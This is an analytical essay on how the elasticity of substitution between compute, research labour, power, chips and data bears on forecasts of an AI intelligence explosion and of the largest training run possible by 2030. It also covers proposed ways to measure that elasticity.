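Epoch AI argues from American manufacturing that ρ is about −0.4, which implies that progress can reach only about six times today's speed if compute is fixed. Tom Davidson calculates that figure in a note for Forethought, assuming that compute and research labour contribute equally at the start. The table shows how quickly the speed of progress approaches its limit as research labour grows.

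| Research labour | ρ = −0.4 | ρ = −0.2 | ρ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10× | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| 1,000× | 4.9 | 10 | 32 |
| 100,000× | 5.5 | 20 | 316 |
| Unlimited | 5.7 | 32 | no limit |

Within Davidson's preferred range for ρ, −0.2 to 0, the choice of value makes little difference to the speed of progress when research labour grows tenfold. When it grows a thousandfold, progress is three times as fast at ρ = 0 as at ρ = −0.2, although Davidson argues that the values differ little until labour has grown about 100,000-fold.

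At ρ = −0.4, the limit would be 2.8 if compute contributed two-thirds of the total at the start, and 16 if it contributed one-third.

Besides his doubts about factory data, Davidson also cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every researcher were as good as the company's best instead of its median employee. Their median guess was six times as fast. At ρ = −0.4, that would be the entire possible gain, so superhuman researchers could add nothing. Either the guess is much too high or ρ is closer to zero.

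He also points out that better algorithms make experiments cheaper. A company whose algorithms become twice as efficient can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability, as well as twice as many AI researchers. In Whitfill and Wu's equation this multiplies both inputs by A. Because F has constant returns to scale,

F(A·K, A·L) = A · F(K, L)

and the condition for an explosion becomes φ + λ > 1 whatever σ is. In the example with φ = 0.5 and λ = 0.7, progress then runs away even with σ below 1. The argument needs algorithms to improve experiments and AI researchers at the same rate. If experiments become efficient more slowly and σ is below 1, they still hold progress back.

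It also fails if the experiments have to be near frontier scale. Companies use better algorithms in their largest models too, so the number of such experiments they can run is still research compute divided by the compute used to train one of those models, and the gain in efficiency cancels out.

### Do experiments have to be large?

Josephson writes in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that a key question in the debate is whether improvements found on small models carry over to large ones. If they do, a company can replace large experiments with many small ones, and its research does not become more expensive as its frontier models grow.

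Some evidence points the other way. Cunningham and colleagues cite Gundlach and others, who found that algorithms for initial training on text improved 2.5-fold a year at frontier scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. If many of the gains appear only in large models, researchers must run large experiments to find them. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) also gives such scale-dependent innovations as a possible reason for a compute bottleneck, but calls the empirical evidence shaky.

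Davidson disputes the bottleneck argument. Training runs have grown much faster than the world's stock of AI chips, so by his account the number of possible near-frontier experiments has fallen over the past ten years. He replies that if these experiments were essential, algorithmic progress should have slowed down, and it has not.

A calculation gives him some support. According to Cunningham and colleagues, better algorithms cut the compute needed to match GPT-2's error by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. If φ is 0.5 and research effort stays constant, an improvement of that size slows the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by a factor of 26 (the square root of 700). If σ were near zero and the number of experiments constant, effort would have stayed constant however many researchers the companies hired, and progress should have slowed by that much. Instead, algorithms improved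 at a fairly steady rate. So σ cannot be near zero, unless φ is close to 1 or x rose because researchers became better at learning from small experiments.

Companies can also choose among research methods. Improving training data or the software around a model may require few large experiments, and Davidson expects companies to rely on whichever method makes the best use of abundant labour. On this view, a single σ understates how easily companies can substitute labour for compute. Epoch AI's *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* puts much more weight on shortages of experimental compute and real-world data.

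### Eight orders of magnitude

A stronger objection to ρ = −0.4, from a commenter on Forethought's note, is that compute per researcher has risen far beyond the range over which economists have measured σ in factories. In the 13 years after AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition model that started the current AI boom, the compute available for AI experiments grew by about eight orders of magnitude and research labour by three or four, so compute per researcher rose at least ten-thousandfold.

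At ρ = −0.4, such a change should have left one input with almost no effect on progress. If compute and labour contributed equally in 2012, one percent more compute would now speed up progress by only about 0.02 percent, and companies should spend about 2 percent of their research budgets on it. But researchers' salaries make up only about a third of the cost of developing a model, according to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. If the two inputs contribute equally today, extra researchers would have been almost useless in 2012. Both implications are implausible, which is good evidence against a σ of 0.7 between researchers and raw FLOP. Davidson accepted this and moved further towards values of ρ above −0.2.

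The objection is weaker if the input is near-frontier experiments, because their number has not grown by orders of magnitude. If that number stayed constant while research labour grew a hundredfold, then at ρ = −0.4 labour's contribution would fall from half to about a seventh, which is lower than its share of spending but not absurdly so. A defender of low σ can also argue that better tools have made each researcher more productive, so effective labour has grown faster than headcount.

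In 2026, some critics proposed replacing the CES function with Charles Jones's model of how research produces ideas. In their preferred version, progress is a product of powers of compute, researcher hours and the stock of existing ideas. They are right that a CES function of this year's inputs cannot show whether this year's ideas speed up next year's research. But a product of powers is a Cobb-Douglas function, so their proposal assumes that σ is 1, which rules out the limit that a scarce input places on progress when σ is below 1. Whitfill and Wu's equation already combines a CES function with feedback from past ideas.

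Cunningham and colleagues don't choose a production function, because they argue that nobody knows its form and that forecasters need only the percentage by which research effort rises when AI models become slightly more capable. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests. In their rough calibration, progress becomes self-sustaining if one more point on the index raises research effort by 15 percent.

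Anthropic's engineers reported that its models made them four times as productive after a 16-point rise, a productivity gain of about 9 percent per point. Cunningham and colleagues think even that figure is too high, so the condition was not met over that period, although they expect the gain per point to be rising. How easily labour and compute can substitute for each other still matters in this approach, because it determines how quickly the productivity gain shrinks once experiments become the bottleneck.

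### An explosion with σ below 1

In Whitfill and Wu's model, the weights on labour and compute never change. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, lets them change as AI takes over more of the work. Research consists of many tasks that cannot easily replace one another, and AI can do a share α of them. The rest need humans. If AI labour were unlimited, research effort could reach at most

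L · (1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ))

where L is now the number of human researchers. When AI learns to do half of the remaining human tasks, this limit doubles at σ = 0 and rises almost sixfold at σ = 0.61, the value Tadepalli uses. A shortage of human researchers therefore does not rule out an explosion with σ below 1, provided that the human share of tasks shrinks fast enough.

AI must also become more efficient, because a fixed stock of chips has to cover more and more tasks. Tadepalli's condition for an explosion is that each doubling of cumulative research more than doubles both the limit and the amount of AI labour. The central estimates, based on data on recent progress, are 3.45 doublings for the limit and 1.07 for AI labour. An explosion occurred in 49 percent of 200,000 simulations that varied the uncertain quantities, but Tadepalli warns against reading this as a probability.

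The value of σ makes little difference to that result. At σ = 0 the central estimate for the limit is still 1.35 doublings, enough to meet the condition. Knowing σ exactly would remove only 2 percent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, while knowing how fast AI becomes more efficient would remove 45 percent.

In Tadepalli's model, compute means the chips that run AI researchers. The model leaves out experiments, so Tadepalli says it cannot show whether they would prevent an explosion. The σ of 0.61 comes from GATE, Epoch AI's model of automation and growth. Modellers generally choose such values with estimates for capital and labour in mind.

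Cunningham and colleagues call Whitfill and Wu's findings on substitution inconclusive, and say it is an open question whether larger training runs require more compute for experiments. More years of the same records will not answer that question. Whitfill and Wu could assume that AI did almost no research before 2025, so headcount was a fair measure of labour. But OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. A regression on current data would also have to count AI labour, which runs on the same chips as the experiments.

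## How the elasticity could be measured for frontier training

Existing estimates of σ describe small training runs, single chips, factories and a few years of company records, but none describes a frontier training run. Researchers could get closer by varying the inputs in controlled sweeps, comparing what companies buy at different prices, studying sudden shortages, or randomly varying research teams' resources. The four designs cover different pairs of inputs and different outputs.

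### Controlled sweeps

In a sweep, researchers train many models with different mixes of inputs, usually model size and training tokens. The output is model quality, measured by loss, and the runs that reach the same loss trace out an isoquant. The method needs no prices and doesn't assume that anyone chose the cheapest mix.

Data already exist for this design. Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, refitted five published grids of language-model runs, including that of Hoffmann and colleagues. They caution that the fitted constants hold only for the architecture, text source and training recipe used in the runs. A σ estimated on an open model may therefore be wrong for a frontier developer's recipe.

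Li and colleagues calculated σ directly from a sweep. They fine-tuned an image classifier under 80 combinations of task difficulty, number of images and model size, with training steps as a further input. Their published σ between images and steps falls from 0.98 for a task with two classes to 0.67 for one with a thousand, and they describe the two-class task as close to Cobb-Douglas. For that task, their fitted constants give a σ of 0.88 between images and steps, and 0.75 between images and model size, where the published figure is also 0.98. The published figures appear to come from a formula that multiplies by powers of the inputs where the scaling law divides by them. This makes almost no difference for tasks with 500 or more classes.

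The choice of formula can also determine the answer in advance. Li and colleagues point out that their scaling law keeps every σ between 0 and 1 regardless of the data, and the Chinchilla law does the same. A sweep can therefore test whether two inputs are complements only if researchers estimate the isoquants directly from the runs or fit a formula that allows σ to be above or below 1. *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026) found that extra text helps large models more than small ones, a pattern the Chinchilla law does not capture. That could mean a lower σ, but the extra exponent that Videau and colleagues add to the law produces a similar interaction without changing the isoquants. Distinguishing between these explanations requires comparing runs with equal loss.

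Small runs take little compute but need careful tuning. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained models of 4 to 268 million parameters with randomly chosen hyperparameters, the settings a developer fixes before training. They saw no scaling law with 4 or 16 configurations per size, and needed 256 for an accurate one. If text grows in proportion to the model, one run with a billion parameters takes as much compute as 1,024 runs with 34 million or 65,536 with 4 million. Training 256 configurations at each of four sizes from 4 to 34 million parameters would therefore take a third of the compute of a single billion-parameter run. Tracing isoquants requires several amounts of text at each size, so the sweep would take a few times more compute.

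Too little tuning would probably bias σ downwards. At 4 million parameters, 7.9 percent of the random configurations came close to the best loss, compared with 28.1 percent at 134 million. A sweep with few configurations therefore makes small models look worse than they are. This exaggerates the benefit of scale and raises the exponents, which lowers σ.

Extrapolation is the greater risk. At 20 tokens per parameter, a billion-parameter run takes 1.2e20 FLOP, less than a billionth of the 2e29 projected for 2030. When Lourie and colleagues fitted the same law to separate samples of 128 runs, the fits agreed near the data but diverged farther from it, because each sample gave a different estimate of the irreducible loss. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) fitted a law to models of 14 and 30 million parameters and predicted the loss of models up to 20 times larger with a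 typical error of about 8 percent.

Accurate loss forecasts are weak evidence for an accurate estimate of σ. In the earlier Chinchilla example with ten times the compute, the lack of extra text raises the loss by less than 8 percent, so an 8 percent error, though small for a loss forecast, would be larger than the entire effect of the missing text. *ScAn-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of methods for fitting scaling laws, found that the law with the best loss predictions was not reliably the best at predicting the right model size for a budget. The right model size, like σ, depends on the balance between inputs.

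A frontier developer could narrow the gap by running a sweep at larger scale. If both Chinchilla exponents are 0.35, five runs on one isoquant, using between a quarter and four times the balanced amount of text, would together take about nine times the compute of the balanced run. If the balanced run used a thousandth of the compute in the 2030 projection, the sweep would take 1.8e27 FLOP, at least 18 times the compute used to train most of Anthropic's 2026 models.

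Sweeps can also vary chips and power, with FLOP as the output. A data centre operator would run the same training job on a fixed power supply with increasing numbers of chips, each at a lower power limit, and measure the whole site's power consumption. The range of chip counts has to be wide. If chips and power contribute equally at the start, 30 percent more chips raise output by 13 percent at σ = 0.5 and by 14 percent at σ = 1, a difference the operator could hardly detect. The result would also depend on how far memory limits the job.

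### Regressions on prices

A regression of input ratios on relative prices can reflect decisions that a sweep of installed hardware misses, such as which chips to buy. Whitfill and Wu ran such a regression with 27 observations of researchers and research compute. Epoch AI has since published two databases that could support similar regressions for other inputs.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) covers the computing capacity that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI used at the end of 2023, 2024 and 2025. That makes 15 observations at most, and the ranges are wide, with DeepMind's 2025 figure between 1.0 and 2.5 million H100-equivalents. Each total combines the capacity used for research, final training runs and serving users.

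These figures cannot be used to estimate σ between chips and power, because Epoch AI calculates computing capacity from companies' power disclosures where it has them. OpenAI's power rose from about 0.2 GW to 1.9 GW in two years, and its estimated capacity rose from 103,000 to 1.7 million H100-equivalents, so capacity per gigawatt grew by nearly 80 percent. That growth reflects Epoch AI's assumptions about which chips OpenAI used and how much power they drew, and a regression would only recover those assumptions.

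Epoch AI's data-centre database covers 86 sites with an estimated 44 percent of the world's AI computing power. It uses satellite images and permits to estimate each site's computing capacity, power, cost and construction dates. Researchers could compare sites with different electricity prices, as economists compare factories with different local wages. If σ is 0.4, a site where power costs 20 percent more relative to chips would have about 8 percent more computing capacity per watt. But AI hardware becomes about 40 percent more efficient each year, so using chips designed three months later would raise capacity per watt by about the same amount. A regression would therefore need data on the exact chips at each site.

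Estimates from site-level data could overstate σ, because a company that moves its older, less efficient chips to places with cheap power changes the mix of chips and power at every site without changing its overall mix.

Nobody outside the AI companies knows the prices they pay for compute. Whitfill and Wu's rental rates only approximate these prices, since the companies also buy many chips outright. If the companies that use the most compute per employee also get the largest discounts, true prices vary more than list prices do. The regression then overestimates the response to a given change in price, and therefore overestimates σ.

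Cunningham and colleagues listed the figures that forecasters have and the ones they would like AI companies to publish. The table combines this list with Epoch AI's databases.

| Input | Public | Missing |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Estimates of total use at five developers | Prices paid; split between final training runs, experiments and serving users |
| Power | OpenAI's totals; estimated capacity of 86 sites | Prices paid; power drawn by each training run |
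| Human researchers | Estimates of total staff | Researchers separate from other staff, by seniority |
| AI labour | OpenAI's report of hundredfold growth in six months | Computing power and spending, by year |
| Data | Almost nothing | Spending on text, human feedback and training problems |
| Training runs | Estimates, scarce since 2024 | Compute for each run |

For data, Cunningham and colleagues suggest building partial estimates of spending from suppliers such as Surge AI and Scale AI. Even with complete spending figures, a regression would also need the price of each input. Pricing data requires deciding what counts as one unit, which is difficult because a page of web text and a mathematics problem written by an expert have little in common.

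### Sudden shortages

Researchers can estimate σ from a shortage of one input if the shortage's causes are unrelated to technology and if the affected companies' technology would otherwise have developed like that of a comparison group. During a shortage, companies often cannot buy more at any listed price, so researchers would have to compare how much output falls, as in the German gas case.

US export controls limit Chinese developers' access to advanced chips, so economists could compare the quality of Chinese and American models to estimate how well researchers, weaker chips or longer training make up for advanced chips. The comparison measures σ only if developers in both countries use equally good algorithms, and the controls themselves give Chinese developers a reason to invent different ones.

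Cunningham and colleagues use an extreme model to illustrate how algorithms and compute interact. Capability is min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute, so better algorithms help only a developer with enough compute to use them. If A is 10, a developer with 1 unit of compute reaches a capability of 1 and a developer with 10 units reaches 100. The difference in compute accounts for a factor of ten, and the other factor of ten comes from algorithms that the smaller developer cannot exploit. They add that the industry may have found algorithms suited to large runs because it expected to have the compute for them. Developers under export controls would instead look for algorithms suited to smaller runs. Researchers could reduce the effect of these differences in algorithms by comparing models that use the same published methods, or by looking only at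 the first months after new controls, provided that Chinese companies had not stockpiled chips.

Researchers could use the memory shortage of 2026 to measure how easily developers substitute between memory and processing power, with FLOP or model quality as the output. The shortage affects every company at once, so a comparison of 2025 with 2026 would mix its effect with that of a year of new chips and methods. Companies that had signed long-term supply contracts before prices rose could serve as the comparison group. This would work only if they signed for reasons unrelated to their plans for new technology, which is doubtful, because a company planning models that need a lot of memory has the most reason to secure a supply.

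Grid-connection delays affect the power ceiling most directly. If two developers order the same chips for two sites and one site waits an extra year for its full connection, researchers could see whether the delayed site's developer runs more chips at lower power. The length of the wait must depend on the local grid, not on the developer's choices, and both sites must have chips of the same generation. If the delayed site installs chips a year newer, its computing capacity per watt will be about 40 percent higher even if σ is zero. Installing gas turbines on the site does not count as substitution, because they supply more power.

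### Experiments on research teams

When the inputs are researchers and research compute, the output is the speed of algorithmic progress. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, propose giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how many innovations they find. Cunningham and colleagues would randomise the number of researchers as well. Random assignment removes the shared trends that weaken the evidence from company records.

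An experiment to measure σ would need either many teams or large changes in inputs. Suppose a company gives some teams twice the researchers, some twice the compute, some both and some neither. If σ = 0.5, progress with both inputs doubled is 12 percent higher than multiplying the two separate gains would predict. If σ = 1, the prediction is exact. If the results of otherwise identical teams typically differ by 30 percent, the company would need at least 100 teams in each group to detect the 12 percent difference. If it increased inputs tenfold instead, progress at σ = 0.5 would be three times the prediction, and two teams in each group could be enough.

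Cunningham and colleagues suggest using AI labour as a cheaper stand-in for human researchers. A company cannot hire ten times as many researchers to measure the elasticity, but it can run ten times as many AI agents. The test would measure the elasticity between AI labour and experiments, which may differ from the elasticity for human researchers because AI agents do some research tasks much better than others. The company would also have to separate the compute that runs the agents from the compute that runs their experiments.

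Teams would also have to keep their discoveries secret until the experiment ends, because the measured effect of the extra resources shrinks if methods spread from well-supplied teams to the others. Ho and Whitfill note that only a company that can afford a frontier-size run can test whether an innovation works at that scale.

### Asking managers

The cheapest measurement Cunningham and colleagues propose is a survey in which managers at AI companies estimate how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both.

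Let G_L and G_K be the answers for researchers and compute alone, and suppose that doubling both doubles progress. The CES function gives

G_L^ρ = s_L·2^ρ + s_K

G_K^ρ = s_L + s_K·2^ρ

where s_L and s_K are the baseline shares of labour and compute. Adding the two lines, and using the fact that the shares add up to 1, leaves

G_L^ρ + G_K^ρ = 1 + 2^ρ

The shares have dropped out, so the answers alone determine ρ and therefore σ. If doubling either input alone gives 1.33 times the progress, ρ = −1 fits, because 0.75 + 0.75 = 1 + 0.5, and σ is 0.5. If the figure is 1.41 for each input, σ is 1.

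Multiplying the two separate answers together gives a quick check. If the product is less than the answer for doubling both inputs, researchers and compute are complements, and if it is more, they are substitutes. This works even when doubling both inputs yields less than double the progress, for example because teams duplicate each other's work. To find σ in that case, the analyst first raises all three answers to the power that turns the joint answer into 2.

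| Twice the researchers | Twice the compute | Twice both | σ | Compute's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.33 | 1.33 | 2 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 1.2 | 1.6 | 2 | 0.71 | 71% |
| 1.41 | 1.41 | 2 | 1 | 50% |
| 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.7 | 2 | 50% |

The first and last rows differ only in the joint answer, yet σ rises from 0.5 to 2, so a survey without the third question could not determine σ. The answers can be checked against the compute share they imply. A share of 71 percent would be consistent with Ho and Whitfill's guess that compute accounts for 59 to 75 percent of research spending.

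The calculation is very sensitive to rounding. If doubling both inputs doubles progress, answers of 1.3, 1.4 and 1.5 for doubling either input alone imply a σ of 0.41, 0.85 and infinity. Few managers can judge a hypothetical to within a tenth. Asking about ten times the input would separate the cases much better, since with equal shares the answer would be 1.8 at σ = 0.5 and 3.2 at σ = 1. However, managers have less experience with changes that large.

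Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* reports interviews in which AI researchers were asked how much faster a past project would have gone with abundant AI labour but the usual compute for experiments. In a CES function with σ below 1, there is an upper limit on how much extra labour can speed up progress when compute is fixed. The researchers' answers approximate that limit, and σ can be calculated from it and the cost shares. However, one project may speed up by more than a company's research as a whole, because a company running all its projects at once has to divide its compute among them.

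Answers also depend on how the question is worded. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, asked 349 technical workers how much more value they create with AI. It distinguishes this from asking how much faster they work, because people take on different tasks once they have AI. A manager's answer might likewise depend on whether they are thinking of next month, when new researchers still need training, or next year, when the company has reorganised around them. Managers who hope for a larger chip budget also have a reason to exaggerate the benefit of compute.

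Existing surveys of AI's effect on productivity cannot replace these questions. METR's *Uplift is insensitive to σ, assuming ~8× code output* models researchers who split their time between coding and other work and produce eight times as much code as before. Their overall gain is about 2.8 times and changes by at most 3 percent as σ between the two kinds of work goes from 0.5 to 2. If the two are complements, researchers move time away from coding, so coding must have sped up more than eightfold to produce that much code. But the extra code is worth less, and the two effects almost cancel.

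### The best design for a 2030 forecast

A sweep over chips and power at a working data centre would do most to improve a forecast of the largest training run in 2030. Power is the lowest of Epoch AI's four ceilings, and developers may have chips to spare. The forecast is also in FLOP, which a sweep measures directly. Regressions would need several more years of prices, and a survey of managers would cover the speed of research rather than the size of a run. The sweep's main weakness is that it tests today's chips, so operators would have to repeat it for each new generation. Researchers could then use grid-connection delays to test whether developers also choose different chips when power is short.

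Outsiders can test a single server, but only the owners of large data centres can measure how cooling and networking respond across a whole site. They keep those records private because competitors could use them, and AI companies do the same with their prices, spending on data and division of compute. But the baseline form of the CES function needs only ratios. An operator could publish its output at 1, 1.5 and 2 times the usual number of chips per megawatt, as a ratio to its usual output, without revealing how many chips it has or what it pays for power. AI companies could publish their managers' three answers as ratios too.

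## The 2030 projection recalculated under different elasticities

In their 2024 projection for Epoch AI, Sevilla and colleagues put the largest training run possible by 2030 at 2e29 FLOP, the limit set by power and the lowest of four ceilings. The CES formula gives the same figure at σ = 0 and a larger one at any higher σ. The results below are original calculations, not published estimates. They test how sensitive the projection is to σ and do not forecast the size of the run.

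### The four ceilings in one formula

Each ceiling is the supply of one input, converted into FLOP at a fixed rate. The natural baseline point is a run that uses its inputs at exactly those rates, with none left over. If C is an input's ceiling and s its weight, the formula becomes

largest run = (Σ s·C^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The size of the baseline run cancels because the CES function has constant returns to scale. The middle values of the ceilings are 2e29 FLOP for power, 9e29 for chips, 3.5e30 for data and 1.7e31 for latency.

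The simplest assumption is that each ceiling has a weight of one quarter. At σ = 0.5, ρ is −1. As multiples of the power ceiling, the four ceilings are 1, 4.5, 17.5 and 85, and their reciprocals add up to 1.29. A quarter of that is 0.323, and its reciprocal is 3.1. The largest run is therefore 3.1 times 2e29, or 6.2e29. At σ = 1 the formula becomes the geometric mean, which is 9 times the power ceiling, or 1.8e30.

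A narrower version keeps only power and chips, which developers buy at market prices and need for every FLOP. The costs that Sevilla and colleagues expect in 2030 give weights of 0.29 for power and 0.71 for chips.

| σ | Four ceilings, equal weights | Gap in years | Power and chips, cost weights | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2e29 | 0 | 2e29 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 2.8e29 | 0.2 | 2.7e29 | 0.2 |
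| 0.5 | 6.2e29 | 0.8 | 4.5e29 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 1.8e30 | 1.6 | 5.9e29 | 0.8 |

The gap in years is how long training runs growing fourfold a year, the trend in 2024, would take to get from 2e29 FLOP to the figure in the table. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* put the growth rate at fivefold a year in November 2026, which shortens the two gaps at σ = 1 to 1.4 and 0.7 years.

Once a developer reaches a ceiling, however, its runs can grow only as fast as supply. The computing power of newly sold chips grows 2.5-fold a year, so closing the same gaps takes 2.4 and 1.2 years. The 2024 projection implied slower growth for power, with US capacity for AI growing 47 percent a year and chips becoming 28 percent more efficient each year. Together these allow 1.9-fold annual growth in FLOP. At that rate, new power would take 1.7 years to provide as many extra FLOP as surplus chips provide at σ = 1.

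Fourfold growth may not last in any case. OpenAI and Anthropic can outgrow the industry only until they use most of its chips. Epoch AI calculates that keeping up fourfold growth after that would require the industry to more than double its capital spending every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027.

### Why a higher elasticity always gives a larger run

The formula is a weighted average of the ceilings, and ρ determines which ceilings affect it most. At σ = 0, only the lowest ceiling matters. As σ rises, the higher ceilings count for more, so the average increases.

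The proof takes a few lines. Suppose ρ and ρ′ are both negative and ρ′ is closer to zero, so that it corresponds to a higher σ. Let k = ρ′/ρ, which lies between 0 and 1. Raising numbers to a power between 0 and 1 compresses the large ones, so the average of the results is at most the average raised to the same power:

Σ s·C^ρ′ ≤ (Σ s·C^ρ)^k

Raising both sides to the power 1/ρ′ reverses the inequality, because ρ′ is negative. The left side becomes the largest run at the higher σ, and the right side becomes the largest run at the lower σ, since k/ρ′ = 1/ρ. A similar argument applies when the inputs are substitutes. The two sides are equal only if all the ceilings are equal, in which case σ makes no difference.

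The minimum is therefore the lowest figure that any CES function can give for these ceilings. This result depends on setting the baseline where the inputs balance, because every σ gives the same figure there. The spread in the table reflects uncertainty about how well an unbalanced mix performs.

### Weights matter as much as the elasticity

An input's weight is the percentage by which output rises when the supply of that input rises by one percent from the baseline. Cost shares are one way to estimate it, but they vary widely with the prices used. Dylan Patel, who runs the research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that AI companies have paid as much as $2.40 an hour to rent an H100 (Patel, in *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, 2026). At the 8.7 cents per kilowatt-hour that data centres paid in 2024, the 1,700 watts needed for that chip cost about 15 cents an hour, or 6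 percent of the rent.

Estimating the weight on power from how a chip's speed responds to power gives much higher values. In the cube-root model of chip power, the weight is one third divided by the share of power that is not fixed, or 0.56 if 40 percent is fixed. Chips use only about 40 percent of a whole site's power, so the site's fixed share could be as high as 60 percent, which would make the weight 0.83.

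| Basis for the weight on power | Weight | Run at σ = 0.5 | Run at σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity as a share of chip rent | 0.06 | 7.4e29 | 8.2e29 |
| Expected costs in 2030 | 0.29 | 4.5e29 | 5.9e29 |
| Equal weights | 0.50 | 3.3e29 | 4.2e29 |
| Chip speed, 40% of power fixed | 0.56 | 3.1e29 | 3.9e29 |
| Chip speed, 60% of power fixed | 0.83 | 2.3e29 | 2.6e29 |

At σ = 0.5, the choice of weight changes the largest run by a factor of 3.2. Moving σ from 0 to 1 at expected 2030 costs changes it by a factor of 2.9.

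The weights based on chip speed are more suitable for a developer short of power, whose electricity bill understates what the power is worth.

There is no good way to choose weights for data and latency, because little is known about what companies spend on data, and latency has no price. If each gets a weight of 5 percent instead of 25, and power and chips split the remaining 90 percent in proportion to their costs, the four-ceiling result at σ = 1 falls from 1.8e30 to 7.5e29.

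### The case for joint optimisation

Economists who expect a larger run object that taking the minimum assumes a developer never changes its plan. With power for 2e29 FLOP and chips for 9e29, such a developer would leave more than three-quarters of its chips switched off. A real developer that foresaw the shortage would plan again from the start. It could order more efficient chips, run them more slowly, train for longer, build where power is available, or move money from chips to research on better algorithms. Each option reduces the loss from the shortage or, at worst, leaves it unchanged, so the elasticity for the whole plan should be higher than for any one pair of inputs.

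In Epoch AI's economic model *GATE* (2025), a planner for the whole economy decides how much to invest in chips, hardware research and software research, and how to divide computing power between training models and running them. The planner makes these choices together to maximize consumption over time.

A planner who divides computing power between training and use can work around a shortage of training compute, because a model that spends more computation on each answer can match one that had a larger training run. In *GATE*, using 10 to 100 times more computation per answer replaces about a tenfold increase in training compute, within a range of a few orders of magnitude. In one example, a model trained with 1e30 FLOP that uses a hundred times the usual computation per answer is as capable as one trained with 1e31 FLOP.

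*GATE* also replaces fixed ceilings on chips with rising costs. If a year's purchases would enlarge the existing stock by a fraction u, the cost per unit is the normal price multiplied by

((a·u + 1)^χ − 1) / (χ·a·u)

where a and χ (chi) set how quickly costs rise. Epoch AI considers values of χ above 2. With a = 1 and χ = 3, adding as much computing power in a year as already exists costs 2.3 times the normal price per unit, and adding twice as much costs 4.3 times. A planner facing such prices expands every input somewhat and never meets a hard limit.

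Data centres could make an adjustment of this kind to their power use with only a small loss of use. According to Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, the US grid would have 76 GW of spare capacity if data centres cut their annual energy use by 0.25 percent, equivalent to 22 hours of full operation, by partly shutting down at peak times. That capacity is more than twice the 30 GW that the 2024 projection allowed for all US AI data centres. Ostrovsky adds that data centres would already be doing this if it were easy, and that proposals for solving the technical problems are at an early stage.

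The argument is stronger for the ability of AI models than for the size of training runs. More computation per answer and better algorithms improve a model without adding FLOP to its training, so they do not raise the 2030 figure.

Developers also have limited time to revise their plans. According to Epoch AI's trends page, a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about 2.1 years to build, so fewer than two complete cycles fit between December 2026 and the end of 2030. *GATE* leaves out two of the four ceilings, data and the training steps that must happen in sequence.

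### Problems with a single elasticity

At σ = 1, the equal-weight formula gives 1.8e30 FLOP, twice as many as the chips could perform at full power. The formula overshoots because it lets surplus data and a distant latency limit make up for a shortage of chips and power, which is physically impossible. For example, raising the latency ceiling tenfold would increase the projected run by 78 percent, even with no additional chips or power.

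A developer can give up chips to buy more of the other inputs, but not to reduce latency. Engineers can reduce delays by linking more chips within each server, connecting servers more directly or designing models with fewer layers, but these design changes have no market price.

Running more chips at lower power makes the delays worse. In the formula that Sevilla and colleagues use, a step in which chips combine their results takes

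7.4 + 2 × (0.6·N + 5·log₂M) microseconds

where N is the number of chips taking part in each server and M the number of servers. In their example of a very large cluster, N is 2.75 and M is 16, which makes about 50 microseconds. If a developer short of power used 4.5 times as many chips and divided the same calculation among all of them, M would rise to about 35 and the delay by 22 percent.

For a fixed batch size, the latency ceiling falls with the 1.5 power of the delay, so it would drop by about a quarter, to 1.3e31, still far above the power ceiling. However, chips and latency work against each other here, whereas the CES formula treats a surplus of one as compensation for a shortage of the other.

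It is more realistic to combine power and chips in a CES function and treat data and latency as plain limits:

largest run = min(CES of power and chips, data, latency)

This gives the power-and-chips figures in the first table, because even the highest, 5.9e29, is well below the data ceiling. The chip ceiling also depends on several inputs. Epoch AI found that the four largest designers of AI chips used over 90 percent of the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory in 2025, but only about 12 percent of the most advanced logic chip production. Spare logic production cannot make up for missing memory, so using a single σ for every pair of inputs would overstate the number of finished chips.

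The elasticity also changes with the mix of inputs. The elasticity between chips and power falls as a developer spreads the same power over more chips. The elasticity between computing power and data rises from zero at the best mix to about 0.74 near the data floor, so one constant cannot describe both patterns. Li and colleagues dropped the CES form because the scaling law for their three inputs (data, training steps and model size) clearly departs from it.

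Assuming a constant σ introduces little error over small changes, but the surplus of chips here is large. With 4.5 times as many chips on the same power, the cube-root model with 40 percent fixed power gives a gain of at most 16 percent, while the CES function that matches it near the baseline gives 40 percent. The power and latency ceilings differ by a factor of 85, far beyond any range over which anyone has measured σ.

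### Chip physics and a newer figure for power

The cube-root model can replace the CES function. With 40 percent fixed power, extra chips stop helping at 1.67 times the normal number per megawatt, and the run reaches 2.3e29 FLOP. With 60 percent fixed power, σ is 0.1 at the start, the best number of chips is 1.11 times normal, and the gain is 1 percent. Most of the surplus chips stay off in both cases.

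Estimates of the power supply have changed much more since the projection. Sevilla and colleagues assumed 30 GW, while Ostrovsky estimates that US AI data centres could demand 100 GW by 2030 if the trend continues. Ostrovsky thinks the United States will probably meet that demand, because operators who can afford the chips can afford the power.

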